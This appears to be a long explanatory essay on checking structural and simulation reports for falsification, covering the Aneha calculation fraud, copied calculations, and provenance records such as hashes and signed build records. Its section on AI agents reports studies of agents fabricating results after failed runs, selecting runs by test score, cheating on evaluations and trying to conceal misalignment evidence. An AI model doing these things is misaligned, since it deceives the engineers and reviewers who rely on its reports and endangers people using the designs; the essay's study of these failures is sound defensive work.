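The most useful check is to compare the total load in the input file with the sum of the reactions in the report, which takes a few minutes and requires no other documents. For example, a steel platform 6 m long and 4 m wide stands on a leg at each corner. The input file contains a deck load of 5 kN/m² (120 kN in total), the platform's own weight of 30 kN, and a 60 kN machine on the centreline, 1.5 m from the left end, for a total of 210 kN. The vertical reactions in the report are 48.75 kN at each left leg and 41.25 kN at each right leg, which add up to 180 kN, 30 kN less than the load in the input file.

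In a static analysis, the total upward force from the supports must equal the total downward load, and solvers normally match the two to within a tiny fraction of a per cent. The missing 30 kN is 14 per cent of the load, which is far too much to be rounding error.

An obvious guess is that the analyst forgot to switch gravity on, since the platform also weighs 30 kN. The separate reactions rule this out. The deck load and the platform's weight act on average at mid-length, so each end carries half of them, or 75 kN. The left end also carries three-quarters of the machine, because the machine is closer to it:

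$$R_{left} = 75 + 60 \times \frac{4.5}{6} = 120 \text{ kN}, \qquad R_{right} = 75 + 60 \times \frac{1.5}{6} = 90 \text{ kN}$$

The report has 97.5 and 82.5 kN, so 22.5 kN is missing on the left and 7.5 kN on the right. A single load with that effect would have to act at

$$x = 6 \times \frac{7.5}{30} = 1.5 \text{ m}$$

from the left end, exactly where the machine stands. The reported run therefore probably had a machine of 30 kN, perhaps from an earlier stage of the project. If the lighter machine caused 90 of the 190 MPa that the report gives for the beam beneath it, the stress with the real machine is 280 MPa, and the beam fails a limit of 250.

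The reviewer should first check that the table covers every support. If a fifth leg under the machine carried 30 kN, the four corner reactions would be the same. The input file would show whether there is a fifth leg.

A report can pass this check and still not match the model. If the reported run had stronger beams of about the same weight, the reactions would add up correctly but the stresses would be wrong. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model is right. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab with less than half the reinforcement it needed, in a project where nobody had done basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model.

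### The calculation books of Hidetsugu Aneha

In November 2005 Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport announced that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who worked mostly as a subcontractor to other architects, had falsified structural calculations for hotels and blocks of flats. His calculations went into a calculation book, the printed record of loads, forces and strength checks required for building approval. The Japan Times' *Certifier hoodwinked on quake proofing* (2005) reported that the first list contained 21 buildings. eHomes, a private company licensed by the state to approve building plans, discovered the fraud through an in-house inspection. It had approved some of Aneha's plans.

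The number grew as local authorities went through his other work. By 30 August 2006 they had confirmed 99 falsified cases among 205 projects, according to the ministry's advisory council (2006) in *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について*. Six private companies had approved 57 of them, and 29 public authorities had approved the other 42. In 33 cases, the building had less than half the resistance to sideways load that the law requires. Officials used that level as the threshold for banning the use of a building because they feared collapse in an earthquake of "upper 5" on Japan's intensity scale, which runs to 7. The wider search also found falsified calculations by other people, which brought the total to 132.

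The clearest account of the method comes from Taito, a ward of Tokyo that had approved a 12-storey block of 53 flats. Its officials explained the case to an emergency committee set up by the minister, and the committee's minutes of 26 December 2005 record the details. The designer entered the building's shape and materials, and the program calculated the loads, the forces in each column and beam, and whether each member was strong enough. The building failed the strength check under the full earthquake load but passed under 0.6 times that load. The calculation report the ward received combined the input, load and force pages from the full-load run with the strength checks from the reduced-load run.

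For one column, the force pages listed a shear force of 868 kN, but the strength check used 522 kN, 60 per cent of that value. The bending moments also differed, but the two parts of the book gave them at different positions, so their ratios are less informative.

After the ministry's announcement on 17 November, ward staff searched their files for Aneha's name, found it, and noticed the reduced values when they read the book. They asked the lead designer for an explanation the next day and cancelled the approval on 24 November, before construction had started.

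Other falsifications were harder to detect. Aichi Prefecture, which had approved four of the hotels, re-examined the papers and found nothing obviously wrong. It discovered that someone had changed the input data partway through only when it redid the calculations itself. Japan ERI, by its own account the largest of the private checking companies, found reduced loads, false values for the strength and stiffness of members, and signs that someone had changed the printed results in a text editor. According to the minutes of 25 January 2006, the head of the ministry's housing bureau told the committee that the early falsifications were timid and hard to spot, but that they had become bold in the last three years, often with passing output from a run with smaller forces simply attached at the back.

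Togo Fujita, the president of eHomes, disputed that the books consisted of pages from different runs. He told the committee that his staff and outside experts had tried and failed to reproduce them that way. He said the software's maker then explained at a meeting on 11 November that users could edit the program's output, which astonished everyone present. Taito's book shows that at least one case involved joined pages, and the council lists both methods. Fujita may well be right about many of the 35 cases his company had identified. But he had an interest in blaming the software, and the ministry revoked his company's licence in May 2006.

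Makino's column *耐震偽装と建築士法等の改正* reports that a court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison and a fine of 1.8 million yen. Investigators concluded that he had acted alone in falsifying the calculations from the start. Developers liked his designs because they were cheap and had few columns and walls.

### Why the reviewers missed it

The law generally allowed 21 days to approve a building of this size. A calculation book for ten storeys could run to 200 or 300 pages, and an official at one checking company said it was impossible to go through everything, according to The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*. At Japan ERI, the eight people who had reviewed Aneha's books each handled an average of 32 structural reviews a month. The company didn't own any structural calculation software until 28 November 2005, eleven days after the scandal broke.

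According to the advisory council's interim report of February 2006, the system relied on architects being competent and honest, so reviewers looked for design mistakes and assumed that the pages of a book belonged together. Many books came from government-certified programs. The emergency committee's final report (2006) describes a widespread belief that the output of a certified program met the law, which reduced the review to a formality. But software makers had kept correcting their programs after certification, so engineers were using versions that the government had not approved.

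Aichi told the committee that nobody could have detected the fraud without effectively redoing the calculation. That defence is persuasive for Aichi's own four hotels, but not for the Taito case, where comparing two numbers for one column would have been enough to detect it. A nationwide inspection after the scandal also found that some public and private offices had skipped checks that needed no suspicion of fraud. They had not looked for error messages or strange values, or had not properly compared the members in the calculation book with those in the drawings.

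Wada, a member of the committee, also blamed the format. The books were almost entirely text and numbers, which even people with 30 years in the profession could barely decipher. If each column had a sketch of its cross-section with the claimed strength beside it, he argued, an engineer would wonder how so little steel could provide so much strength. This check would also catch a book whose pages are all consistent with one another but describe an impossible column.

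### What the reform required

Parliament amended the building law in June 2006, and the changes took effect a year later. Buildings above a certain height, and others that need advanced calculations, had to pass a second review of the structural calculations. If the designer had used a certified program, the applicant had to submit the input data in electronic form along with the calculation book, so that the second reviewers could rerun the program. The amendment also made an inspection during construction compulsory for blocks of flats with three or more storeys and raised the penalties. Before then, the heaviest penalty for a designer under the building law was a fine of 500,000 yen.

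The demand for input data arose because, as acknowledged in the interim report, no program can fully prevent people from altering results after they are printed or converted to PDF.

Having the designer's own data also removes a difficulty the investigation had faced. Recalculating from paper requires someone to decide how much load the piles can bear or which part of a wall will give way first, and Fujita pointed out that these are design decisions. Offices that recalculated the same building found different shortfalls in strength. According to the committee's final report, some buildings failed one recalculation but passed when they were modelled another way. With the original input data, a reviewer can check whether the book matches the model before arguing about whether the model is right.

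After the reform, reviewers still had to examine calculations from uncertified programs in detail for signs of fraud. The reform also made ordinary approvals more laborious. In *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008), Japan's association of structural engineers complained that some reviewers misunderstood the rules and asked for checks the rules did not require, though it did not object to the purpose of the second review.

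### Copied pages and familiar names

False calculations can also be consistent. CROSS's *Fraudulent use of calculations from another engineer* describes a British firm that had calculated whether a building with a rooftop extension could lose one part of its structure without a much larger collapse. The firm issued its calculations as unprotected PDFs, which a contractor passed to another engineer. That engineer changed the font, replaced the firm's name on every page, covered the logos and submitted the calculations for a different project, a high-risk building, but missed one image that still showed the firm's name. A building control officer, who checks such submissions for the authorities, recognised the copy and told the firm.

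The arithmetic in copied calculations is correct because an engineer did it properly for another real structure. A reviewer has to compare the spans, storeys and loads in the calculations with the drawings of the building that needs approval to find the fault. The firm whose work was copied estimated that going to court would cost £40,000 to £50,000. It now protects its calculations and reports before sending them out, which slows copying, but a locked PDF may still contain results from the wrong model.

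A printout's professional appearance is poor evidence of where its numbers came from. Anyone with editing software can reproduce a program's logo, page frame and version number. In Aichi's four cases, a certified program produced the books, so the layout was authentic even though the data were falsified.

Matching file names do not prove that the reported results came from the submitted file. If the report on the plate used Monday's version of plate_final.inp, and the analyst saved a thinner plate over it on Wednesday, the submitted file would have the right name but give different stresses. A hash recorded for Monday's file would not match the hash of the submitted file, because software computes a hash from the file's contents.

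## What AI agents do when they run and report analyses

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents sometimes report results selectively or fabricate them. Most of this evidence is from agents doing scientific or machine-learning research. No published study appears to have measured how often engineering simulation agents leave out unfavourable runs. Benchmarks in that field mainly measure whether the agent gets the simulation right.

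### Success rates of simulation agents

Several of these benchmarks use OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating fluid flow. The agent reads a description of the problem, writes the input files and runs the solver. *Foam-Agent* (Yue et al., 2025) measured success as the share of 110 cases that executed. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) also requires the result to agree with a reference solution.

The stricter test makes a large difference. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foam-Agent ran ten of the benchmark's 16 hard cases, which were written by experts. But under the stricter test, the best success rate on those 16 cases was 25 per cent (four cases) until *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reported 44 per cent (seven cases) for an agent called FlamePilot.

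*FEABench* (2025) asked language models to operate the commercial finite element program COMSOL. The best strategy produced commands that ran 88 per cent of the time, though commands that run can still give wrong answers. *FEM-Bench* (2025) gave ten models 33 tasks in writing finite element code. They could reliably write the basic parts of a linear analysis, but consistently failed when the analysis had to account for how the structure's shape changed under load. The models also had to write tests that accept correct code and reject faulty code, and almost none of these tests worked on the hardest tasks, such as buckling. A model that can't write a test for buckling may also fail to recognise a run that stopped because the structure buckled. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) let agents run and revise their code on the same benchmark, and some still submitted finished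 but incorrect work that their own checks had not caught.

Some recent results are much better. The agent in *MarkovSim* (2026) attempted six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs gave answers within 10 per cent of the reference. One of the other two ended without a result, which anyone would notice. The other had an error of −198 per cent. If that is a percentage of the reference value, the answer was −0.98 times the correct one, so a reviewer who checked its size but not its sign would have accepted it.

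The benchmark by Qu and colleagues, in which agents simulate wind around buildings, comes closest to testing for misreporting. An agent can earn 60 points for complete files, logs and records, and another 40 if a separate program can recompute its reported numbers from the raw output and those numbers agree with a reference. A basic agent earned at least 60 points on 28 of 30 tasks, but earned points for its numbers on only six. Adding automatic checks during the work raised the number of tasks with numerical points to 17.

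A missing numerical score doesn't mean that the reported number was false. In one task, the basic agent solved all three cases but left the first case's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence, so the scoring program could not recompute the result. The score would be the same whether the omission was an oversight or an attempt to hide the data.

### When a run does not converge

None of these benchmarks scores whether an agent reports that a run failed to converge. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, the most common genuine failure was a case that the agent completed but a later check rejected, because the solution had diverged, the results were wrong or the case had missed the benchmark's pass mark. The benchmark included that check, but an engineering office would have to build its own.

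Failed attempts can also disappear from the record without any decision by the agent. *PDE-Agents* reports a final success rate of 97.8 per cent, against 85.4 per cent at the first attempt. Its logging software copies the latest run number onto every step of a task, so a task that needed three attempts looks the same as a task that needed one. The developers had to count solver calls to find the retries.

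In one documented case, an agent misreported a measure of solution quality. While the improved agent in the wind benchmark was working on the three-case task, an automatic review found that its reported continuity errors, which measure how well the computed flow conserves mass, did not match the solver's logs. The review also found a wrong thermal setting at the ground, which the agent corrected before rerunning all three cases.

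AI agents seem to fabricate values much more often when a tool fails without reporting an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested how often agents assert a value that their tool did not return. When the tool reported an error, they did so in at most 1.2 per cent of cases. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the rate was between 30 and 47 per cent, depending on the instructions. For other faults that the tool did not signal, such as corrupted or outdated data, it ranged from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

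Simulation software can also exit normally after a failure. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a study of agents that search for new materials, reports that this happened during tests of its equipment, when a simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. The study then required agents to judge success from the files a run produces. The tool-failure experiment suggests that an agent is more likely to invent a stress value if the solver exits normally without producing one than if it stops with an error message, although nobody seems to have tested this with a structural solver.

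Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed agents fabricating simulation results in *PRBench*. They asked agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent scored 34 per cent, and no agent fully reproduced any of the papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code and then ran into errors, slow runs or convergence problems. It then filled the output files with hard-coded numbers, fitted curves or results from simplified formulas rather than finding the cause, although the instructions prohibited hard-coded output. In a calculation of the quantum states of many particles, for example, the scripts plotted decay curves with preset constants and did not use the simulation. Qiu and colleagues don't give a rate for this behaviour, but they note that it is hard to detect from the final files, which have the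 required format.

### Selection after the results are in

The best-controlled experiment on selection comes from machine learning. Researchers there train a model on one part of the data, choose between versions using a second part (the validation set), and keep a third (the test set) for a single final measurement. Choosing a version by its test score is like choosing a mesh because the bracket passes with it.

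Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. They took five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on all three parts of the data, and recorded which one the system chose. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and let the system choose again. Each system made 200 choices under each condition:

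| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training, original test scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst in training, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so heavily. At least part of the cause is their design. Each system has a scoring step that decides which version to develop or report, and the developers gave that step access to the test results, though they could remove that access.

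The same systems also used data they had not been told to use. Luo and colleagues deliberately added errors to the test data, so that a sound method could be expected to reach only 80 or 70 per cent accuracy. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 made up its own data or used only part of the data provided, and in three of those it reported 100 per cent accuracy. Some of the finished papers did not mention the substitution.

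However, Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked a flattering measure of performance. When they offered two equally valid measures, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order in which the instructions listed them, which is a poor way to choose but isn't biased towards good results. With one order, it used only the first measure in all 20 runs, whether or not that measure gave the better score.

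They also tested how well an AI auditor could detect the faults. For each of four kinds of fault, half of the projects it examined had the fault, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51 per cent of the time across the four kinds, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time. It detected selection after the fact in 32 per cent of the affected projects from the paper alone and in 67 per cent with the logs and code, and in both cases it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects. If ten reports in 100 had this fault, an auditor with the logs and code would flag about seven of them, along with 24 sound ones. The test used one AI model, and human reviewers might do better or worse.

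A more recent case, from Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), resembles the analyst who keeps trying seeds. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the improper selection was removed.

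### Real numbers from the wrong run

*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and asked them to run experiments and write a paper on each. None of the papers met the standard the scientists had set. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined all 135 papers, only 21 of which an AI judge had passed on research integrity. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, and the other six agents wrote none.

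GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its favourable ratings of its own papers call for some caution. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it ranked the companies in the same order but passed 12 papers instead of six. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the pass rate.

Most failures were mismatches between what the paper said and what the agent did. The method described in the paper did not match the code in 52 per cent of the checks that compared them, such as when a paper claimed ten seeds and the agent had run nine. The judge recorded selective reporting in only 5 per cent of the relevant checks, and hard-coded values in 1 per cent. The figure for selective reporting may be too low, because a judge can't detect an omitted run unless the agent left a trace of it.

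Human annotators then traced 256 individual numbers in 18 of the papers. They found 53 results without proper support. Six of these were not in the agent's files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, run or quantity. One paper reported the result of a single seed as an average over three seeds. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, and the only matching value in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

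Such misplaced numbers can count as fabrication under the first section's definition. Checking only whether each reported number appeared in the agent's files would have missed at least 87 per cent of the unsupported ones, because those numbers were in the files.

### Pressure, requests and cheating

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested whether coding agents search for favourable statistics when asked. Two agents each analysed the same data 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. For one agent, the share of estimates that were clearly negative rose from 19 to 26 per cent, a change within the margin of error. But the number of its written conclusions that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, and the number that quoted a decision rule fixed in advance fell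 from ten to two. The other agent did not follow the instruction in this way, so the behaviour depends on the model.

The first agent's behavior is like reporting nearly the same stresses for a bracket but changing the conclusion about whether it is safe. A reviewer who compared only the numbers with the result file would find little wrong.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a set of 33 situations in which an agent can complete its task only through misconduct. Agents committed less undisclosed fabrication when the instructions did not explicitly press them to complete the task, but they still generated artificial data.

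Agents can also refuse to falsify results. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked agents to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.850 because the original value contradicted the hypothesis. Two agents identified this as data fabrication and left the file unchanged. But a request this explicit is easy to recognise. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* describes another benchmark, which found that models are more likely to help with misconduct when the request is less explicit. An engineering agent may be more likely to receive a request of that kind, such as "Make sure the report supports approval."

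An agent may also disclose a weakness that makes its result worthless. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a simulation of 400 farmers in which an agent assumed that cooperatives pay more reliably than private buyers, then found that farmers fared better with cooperatives. The agent acknowledged in its paper that the result followed from the assumed values. An engineering agent could choose support stiffnesses that bring the stress below the limit and state them in the report. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the supports were realistic, even though the agent had not reported selectively.

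In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported detecting cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared.

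METR estimated how long a task the model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR published all three estimates and called none robust. Someone who saw only the highest would get a very different impression of the same runs.

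This evidence is limited because, according to METR, the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI itself acknowledges instances of cheating and fabrication in its documentation for GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

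### Whether this applies to structural design

The rates in these experiments can't serve as estimates for an engineering office, because writing a research paper is very different from checking a bracket. Research questions are open-ended, and some of the tests deliberately give the agent a task it can't complete honestly. A bracket has a stated load and limit, and a reviewer can check the reactions by hand.

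But the difference may not always favour the engineer. A design either meets a stress limit or fails it, and an agent can try another mesh in minutes. The physics tasks in *PRBench* also had definite numerical answers, yet agents fabricated data in several of them. No study settles the question, but I expect routine linear analyses to be safer than difficult nonlinear ones, where runs often fail.

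People also misreport results without AI, as Chubu Electric's staff and Hidetsugu Aneha did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results from published psychology papers found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers, though many of these were presumably accidental. Showing that agents misreport more often than engineers would require giving both the same designs and deadlines.

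### Three explanations

An agent may misreport because it can't do the work, because its training rewarded results that pass, or because it is deliberately trying to get a bad design approved. The evidence for these explanations differs greatly.

There is plenty of evidence that agents can't do some of this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Many of the misplaced numbers in the *Into the Unknown* papers also look like poor record-keeping. But inability explains only why a simulation failed, not why the failure went unreported, because an agent that can't get a run to converge could still say so.

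Training may explain some of the fabrication. If a developer rewards a model for passing an automatic check that can't distinguish computed numbers from invented ones, the model gets the same reward for either. The cheating that METR observed fits this account. Other explanations fit some of the fabrication equally well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually depart from their original instructions during long tasks. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found faked results in more than half of ten research tasks and notes that its agents had no way to flag an idea as impractical. The selection that Luo and colleagues found came from a scoring step in the software, so it is weak evidence about how the underlying models were trained.

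None of these experiments shows an agent trying to get an unsafe structure built. The most worrying observation is in METR's account. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment alone doesn't establish sabotage, since a model that cheats to earn a reward also has a reason to hide the cheating. METR considered the behaviour fairly overt and thought more serious tendencies would probably have been detected too.

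An experiment could separate the explanations better. Suppose the true peak stress in a bracket is 260 MPa. Researchers give the same agent the same model many times, with a limit of 250 MPa in half the trials and 300 MPa in the other half, and log every run where the agent can't alter the record. If the report understates the peak in about 10 per cent of trials under both limits, incapacity is the likely cause, because the errors don't depend on whether the bracket passes. If the rate is 10 per cent with the higher limit and 40 per cent with the lower one, the agent is responding to the prospect of failure.

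The researchers could then tell the agent that a well-documented "does not pass" counts as a completed task. A sharp drop in misreporting would suggest that the agent had been trying to get a pass. To find out whether training caused this, they would need to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for passing the check and the other for reporting accurately.

If an agent were sabotaging the design, its misreporting would continue even when an honest report earned full credit, and might become more common when a failure of the part would hurt people. The agent's written reasoning could also help identify sabotage, especially if it described a plan to cause harm. A harmless explanation would be weak evidence against sabotage, because a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

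Researchers can't distinguish these patterns from a single false report, so they need to repeat the experiment many times. This is easier with agents than with engineers, who will remember the answer once they have analysed the bracket. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out, for statistical work, that researchers can reset an agent and replay it on altered data.

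## Provenance records and what they prove

Comparing hashes can show that the submitted plate model differs from the one the analyst saved on Monday, but it can't show which of them produced the stress plot in the report. To find that out, the reviewer needs a provenance record, which ties a reported figure to the run, inputs, software and processing steps behind it. A good record makes it hard to pass off an invented figure as a real one, but it is much weaker evidence that the analyst has not left out other runs.

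### A record for one stress plot

Suppose Figure 7 of the plate report shows a peak bending stress of 205 MPa, against a limit of 250 MPa. The plate was 12 mm thick in the run behind the figure, but it is 10 mm thick in the delivered file. For the same bending moment, the stress is proportional to one over the thickness squared, so the thinner plate peaks at

$$205 \times \left(\frac{12}{10}\right)^2 \approx 295 \text{ MPa}$$

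and the delivered design fails.

A record that would expose this starts with a hash of the input file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the thickness gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair for SHA-256. If the input file reads its mesh or material data from other files, those files need hashes too.

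The record then needs the solver's version, the machine, the times and the full command that started the run, because a load factor typed into the command can override the input file. When the run ends, software hashes the log and the result file. The plot adds a second step, with the post-processing script, the version of the plotting program and the finished figure. The version matters because the program may average stresses by default without any line in the script to say so. The whole record fits in a small table (the hashes here are invented, and shortened to four characters):

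| Step | Used | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Solver run, Monday 14:02–14:41, machine 17, solver 8.2, full command | plate_final.inp (7c1e) | plate.log (52ab), plate.res (e09d) |
| Plot, Monday 15:10, plotting program 5.1 | plate.res (e09d), plot_stress.py (1f44) | figure_7.png (b3d8) |

The reviewer starts from Figure 7. Its hash is b3d8, which the second row lists as the output of the plotting step. That row also names a script and a result file, and the delivered copies of both match the recorded hashes. The result file came from Monday's run, which used an input file with the hash 7c1e. But the delivered plate_final.inp has the hash 94fa, so Figure 7 shows the results of a real run that used a different input file from the delivered one.

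A break elsewhere would have different possible causes. If the figure's hash is missing from the record, someone may have edited the picture, or a word processor may have compressed it, so the reviewer should ask for the original image file. If the result file doesn't match, a later run may have overwritten it. If the script doesn't match, the analyst may have changed the plot settings afterwards, or only tidied the comments.

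Hashes also change when files differ in ways that don't matter to engineers. Windows and Unix mark the ends of lines differently, so converting a text file from one to the other changes its hash. *BagIt* (Kunze, 2018), a specification for packaging files with a list of their hashes, warns that one common hashing tool can treat line endings differently on different systems. Many result files also contain the time of the run, so rerunning the same model can produce a file with a different hash even if every stress is identical. Anyone who repeats the run therefore has to compare the numbers rather than the hashes.

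### Tools that keep such records

The table above roughly follows PROV, a vocabulary for provenance from the web standards body W3C. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three main terms. Files and other things are entities, the steps that use or produce them are activities, and the people or programs responsible are agents. In the primer's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the record to trace the chart back to the data grouped by region and then to the government's original dataset, and to find out who made the chart. The newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supply part of the record. PROV gives them a common way to write it down but doesn't capture anything by itself.

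In its simplest form, an RO-Crate is a folder of files with one metadata file that describes them and how they relate. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extends the format to record runs, including the tool, its inputs and outputs, the start and end times, the person responsible and whether the run succeeded. A user can describe separate steps carried out by hand, an automated workflow as a whole, or every step inside the workflow. RO-Crate also works with BagIt, and the BioCompute Objects project, which documents analyses in biology, puts one inside the other to add a hash for every file.

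AiiDA, a free program from computational materials science, both starts simulation runs and records them. *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (Huber, Zoupanos and colleagues, 2020) describes how it stores every input, calculation and output as a node in a graph, with links that show which calculation used or created what. The contents of a node can't change once AiiDA has stored it. According to *A Python workflow definition for computational materials design* (2025), AiiDA has since spread to several other fields. If a calculation with identical inputs is already in the database, AiiDA can return the stored outputs instead of computing them again, so repeating a run in the analyst's own database may not test anything.

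Engineering companies are more likely to have a simulation data management system, a database for models, results and the links between them. NAFEMS's *What is simulation data management* (2015) recommends that users be able to trace each result to its input data and the software version that produced it. It also advises capturing this information automatically during the run, because people make mistakes when they type it in. The Modelica Association's *SSP Layered Standard Traceability* (2025) defines file formats for exchanging such information between companies. The files document a simulation task in seven phases, from analysing the task to confirming that the results meet its objectives. Each file is a snapshot, so the tools that store it have to keep any history of earlier versions.

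### The argument for a complete record

If a reviewer could demand such a record for every project, it might seem that nobody could get away with an invented figure or a hidden run. The argument has four premises:

1. A system that the analyst cannot edit makes the record.
2. The system records post-processing as well as solver runs.
3. Someone reads the record.
4. Every run passes through the system.

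If all four are true, the reader can find invented figures, because they have no run behind them, and discarded runs, because they are still on the list. The first three are enough to deal with invented figures, since the reviewer can reject any figure without a record. Hidden runs are harder to rule out because the reviewer doesn't know what to ask for.

### Who controls the record

If the record is a spreadsheet on the analyst's computer, the analyst can replace 7c1e with 94fa in the first row and every hash will match, because the files are all unchanged. The record would then be false, since the 10 mm model did not produce that result file. Checking the hashes cannot reveal this, because a hash identifies a file without recording where it came from.

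How much a digital signature helps depends on who signs. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the list of files and hashes, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that list. Kunze notes that BagIt's hash lists protect against accidental corruption but not deliberate attack, and suggests signatures to guard against attack. But if the analyst holds the key, a signature proves only that the analyst vouches for the list, not that the list is true. It still has some value, because the analyst can't later deny having submitted the list.

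Software companies have a similar problem, because their customers can't tell whether a program came from the published source code. SLSA, a standard for recording how a program was built, defines three levels. At the lowest level, the record only has to exist, which is enough to catch mistakes. At the next level, a shared platform generates and signs the record, so customers can detect changes made after the build. At the highest level, the signing key must also be out of reach of any build step that the user controls. An engineering office could do the same with a server that runs the solver, writes the record and signs it without giving analysts access to the key.

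Even at its highest level, the standard lets users supply the hash of the finished product themselves. In a stress analysis, an analyst could supply the hash of a result file from a different model, so the server should compute the hash itself. The standard also allows a build to call on computers outside the platform. A recorded "run" could therefore fetch a finished result file from somewhere else, so the record would have to show that the solver had run.

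Even the highest level doesn't cover a dishonest insider who operates the platform. The analyst and the people who run the server often work for the same company, and that company may want the design approved, as Chubu Electric wanted an early restart. A server at an outside firm would be more independent, but it costs more, and some clients won't allow their designs to be sent off-site.

An AI agent that can run any command on its computer can usually edit a log file in its working folder. The recording software should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine. This is easy to set up before the agent starts, but adding it later can't rule out edits the agent has already made.

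### Plots made by hand

A graph that covers the solver runs but not the plots ends at the result file, so it doesn't show where the report's figure came from. The design in *AiiDA* (2015), the paper that introduced the program, requires every step that turns one piece of data into another, even a simple copy, to appear in the graph as a calculation. In practice, coverage depends on how the analyst writes the script. Huber and colleagues explain that adding one line above a function makes AiiDA record every call to it. A function without that line still runs, but it won't appear in the graph.

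Engineers also make many plots by hand. They open the result file in a viewer, rotate the part, hide a pin, adjust the colours and save the picture. Leo and colleagues' format can describe manual steps, but someone has to write the description, and "plotted von Mises stress in the viewer" leaves out the hidden pin. If the viewer can save its settings or a list of commands, it is better to save them and produce the final figure from that file. The record can then include the file's hash, and a reviewer can open the file and make the pin visible again.

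Recording post-processing preserves evidence of fabrication but doesn't prevent it. Some agents in *PRBench* wrote scripts that drew curves from preset constants instead of simulation output. A provenance record would link such a figure to its script, but an automatic hash check would pass because the script would match its recorded hash. Only someone who opened the script, or noticed that it had never read a result file, would find the fabrication.

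### A record that nobody reads

SLSA's documentation says that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". It recommends checking that a trusted platform signed the record, that the hash matches the delivered file, and that the settings match those expected. Any unrecognised setting should count as a failure.

A program can compare the hashes and signatures in seconds, and it can compare the settings too if someone has recorded the expected values. It can flag a load factor of 0.6 in the command, but an engineer has to decide whether the factor was left over from a test or belongs to a legitimate load combination. If an office accepts every record with a green tick, it has checked only that the files belong together.

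The earlier cases suggest that the main weakness is often in how records are read. The two contradictory shear forces in Aneha's calculation book were in Taito ward's files before anyone noticed them. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor also missed many cases of selection, even with the full logs and code. Reviewers could probably do better if they could look up specific facts in the record, such as how many runs used a given mesh and which of those exceeded the limit.

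### Runs outside the system

A reviewer who traces a figure back through the provenance record won't find a discarded run, even if the record contains it, because the figure doesn't depend on that run. The *Graph concept* page of AiiDA's documentation gives the example of someone who starts with 100 crystal structures, picks one and simulates it. The history of the data contains only the simulation of the chosen structure. AiiDA can also record how the user chose it, but only if the user did so through a workflow that AiiDA ran.

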